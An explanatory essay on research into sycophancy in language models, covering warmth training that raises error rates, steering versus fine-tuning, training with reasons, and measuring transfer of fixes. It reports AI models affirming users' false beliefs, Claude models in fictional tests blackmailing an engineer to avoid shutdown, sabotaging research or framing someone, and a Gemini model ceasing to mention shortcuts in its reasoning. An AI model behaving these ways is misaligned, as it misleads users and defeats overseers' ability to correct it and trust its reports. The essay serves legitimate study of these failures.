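Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that training a model for one style can change much more than its style. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer tone while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, two Llama models, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B.

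The researchers tested the original and warm versions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. In some tests they added a sentence about the user's feelings, a mistaken belief, or both. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model replies, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

The paper's summary puts the rise in error rates at 10 to 30 percentage points. The averages across models and tasks were at the lower end of that range or below it:

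| What the user's message added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The figures come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief. They also made more mistakes when the user had expressed no view, so sycophancy can't account for the whole increase.

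The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, while the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. All five refused harmful requests at similar rates. Warm answers were about 16% shorter, but after the researchers adjusted for length, warmth still added 7.0 points to the error rate on plain questions. A developer who checked only the standard tests would have seen little sign of a problem.

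To test whether any retraining would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on colder versions of the same conversations, with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Llama 70B improved somewhat, while GPT-4o and Qwen changed little. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

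So training for warmth, rather than retraining in general, probably caused the extra errors. Removing warmth also doesn't seem to be a reliable way to make a model more accurate, since only one of the three models clearly improved with cold training. The cold replies differed from the warm ones in other ways too, such as how concise they were, so Llama 70B may have improved for another reason.

Asking for warmth in a system prompt, which a developer might consider a harmless change of tone, also tended to lower accuracy, but less consistently than training for warmth did. The largest drops, of 12 points for Llama 70B and 14 for Qwen, came when users stated a false belief.

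The experiments used models from 2024 and simpler training than commercial developers use. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a developer could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train on examples of people disagreeing kindly, but they tested neither approach. Their results are a reason to check a release such as OpenAI's August 2025 warmth update for sycophancy, but they don't show that the update made GPT-5 more sycophantic.

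### How both results can hold

The two studies seem at first to conflict. In one, increasing praise had little effect on agreement, but in the other, a warmer style increased agreement.

Part of the explanation is that warmth and praise differ. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth to include empathy, informal language, words such as "we" and "validating language". Vennemeyer and colleagues measured only compliments and did not test whether emotional validation has its own direction. In their later work on praise, they classify "I understand why you feel that way" as validation because it doesn't evaluate the user. Validation may be more closely tied to agreement than compliments are.

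Steering adds only a chosen direction, whereas training can shift the model along any direction that makes the example answers more likely. People often soften or withhold the truth to be kind, so the text models learn from may link a warm tone with giving in to the other person. If it does, training for the tone can increase both behaviours even though the model represents them separately.

As a simplified example, let the first number in a pair stand for warm tone and the second for agreement with false claims. Steering might change the model by (3, 0), while warmth training changes it by (3, 1). If the developer later responds to complaints by subtracting only the tone, (3, 0), the warmth-trained model is left at (0, 1). It sounds as neutral as it did originally but agrees with more false claims.

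Neither study tested this possibility. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their cold models from the originals, not from the warm versions, so they did not test whether cooling a warm model restores its accuracy. Researchers could train a model to be warm, then train it to be cold, and present it with the same false beliefs at each stage. They could also measure how far each round of training moves its hidden states along the direction for sycophantic agreement.

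### Training on the test or on the reasons

Even when developers target the behaviour itself, the fix may work only in familiar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this problem using misbehaviour more serious than sycophancy. In fictional tests, Claude models acting on their own sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

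The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on invented cases, similar to the tests, in which the assistant always passed up the chance to misbehave. They then tried similar cases in which the assistant also discussed its values and explained its decision. In a third set of examples, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests.

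| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, good behaviour only | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, with reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Cases like the tests, with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like cases, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on a separate automated audit covering a wider range of situations. Training on test-like cases had improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on the separate audits.

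Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on such a test is likely to "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". The developer can also lose a test that used to reveal the problem. Anthropic used cases like these to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained using the newer methods.

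The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, few of which resembled the tests. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The blackmail test scores what the model does, so merely reciting the documents or calling itself honest would not improve its score.

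These experiments didn't measure sycophancy, and they mostly used two of Anthropic's smaller models. A comparable experiment on sycophancy would train one model to reject a large set of false claims, and another to advise users who are tempted to flatter a friend or hide bad news, explaining why honesty would serve the friend better. Researchers would then test both models on kinds of false claims and poor work that neither had seen in training. The closest published result is for Claude Opus 4.7, whose sycophancy fell on other subjects after training on relationship advice, though Anthropic couldn't isolate the effect of that training.

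Developers can also accidentally train a model to stop mentioning what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. According to the passage of Google's report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent during a small training run, while the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

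### Is there a single disposition to change?

These findings raise an objection to the idea that a fix can reach an "underlying disposition". If praise and agreement have separate directions inside a model, "sycophancy" may be a label for several unrelated habits. Developers would then have no single disposition to change, and it would make little sense to ask whether a fix was merely cosmetic.

Behavioural evidence supports part of this objection. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 gave excessive praise in 53.9% of its answers about moral reasoning, more than three times its overall rate. Even a narrower label can cover different behaviours. Wu and colleagues compared two tests of how models respond when users push back, one of them set in medical conversations with increasing pressure, and found that the tests ranked the models differently.

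But a disposition doesn't need a single cause. Glass and dry biscuits are fragile for different physical reasons, but knowing that they are fragile still lets us predict what will probably happen if we drop them. Similarly, a model has a disposition to accept false claims if its behaviour in some situations helps us predict its behaviour in new ones, whether the mechanism is one direction in its hidden states or many.

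This definition turns the dispute into something researchers can measure. After a developer trains on one situation, they can calculate

transfer = fall in an untrained situation / fall in the trained situation

A value near 1 means the fix carried over almost fully, and a value near 0 means it had almost no effect beyond where the developer applied it. In this invented example, a developer tries two ways to stop a model from accepting false sums.

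| Rate of sycophancy | Before | Narrow fix | Broader fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims about arithmetic (trained) | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| False claims about medicine (untrained) | 40% | 38% | 12% |
| Undeserved praise for essays (untrained) | 40% | 39% | 37% |

Transfer to medical claims is 0.06 with the narrow fix and 0.8 with the broader one. Transfer to praise is below 0.1 with both. The broader fix changed a disposition to accept false claims, but there is no sign of a wider disposition that also covers praise. The model became less likely to agree with mistakes, but it would be misleading to call it less sycophantic.

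The objection therefore holds against broad claims about sycophancy but not against narrower ones. It would be stronger if behaviour never carried over between situations, but in the advice experiment, training in one setting changed behaviour in a very different one. When the ELEPHANT researchers trained against validation, the effect carried over to some measures but not others.

The definition leaves testers to judge which new situations to include. A developer who tests only slight variations on the training examples will find nearly perfect transfer. Testers can reduce this problem by choosing the situations before they see the results and by including some in which the model has a different task, such as reviewing code instead of answering a question.

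A stock phrase may predict how a model behaves, but that can stop being true once a developer trains the model not to use the phrase. Testers therefore have to measure the behaviour again in the new version.
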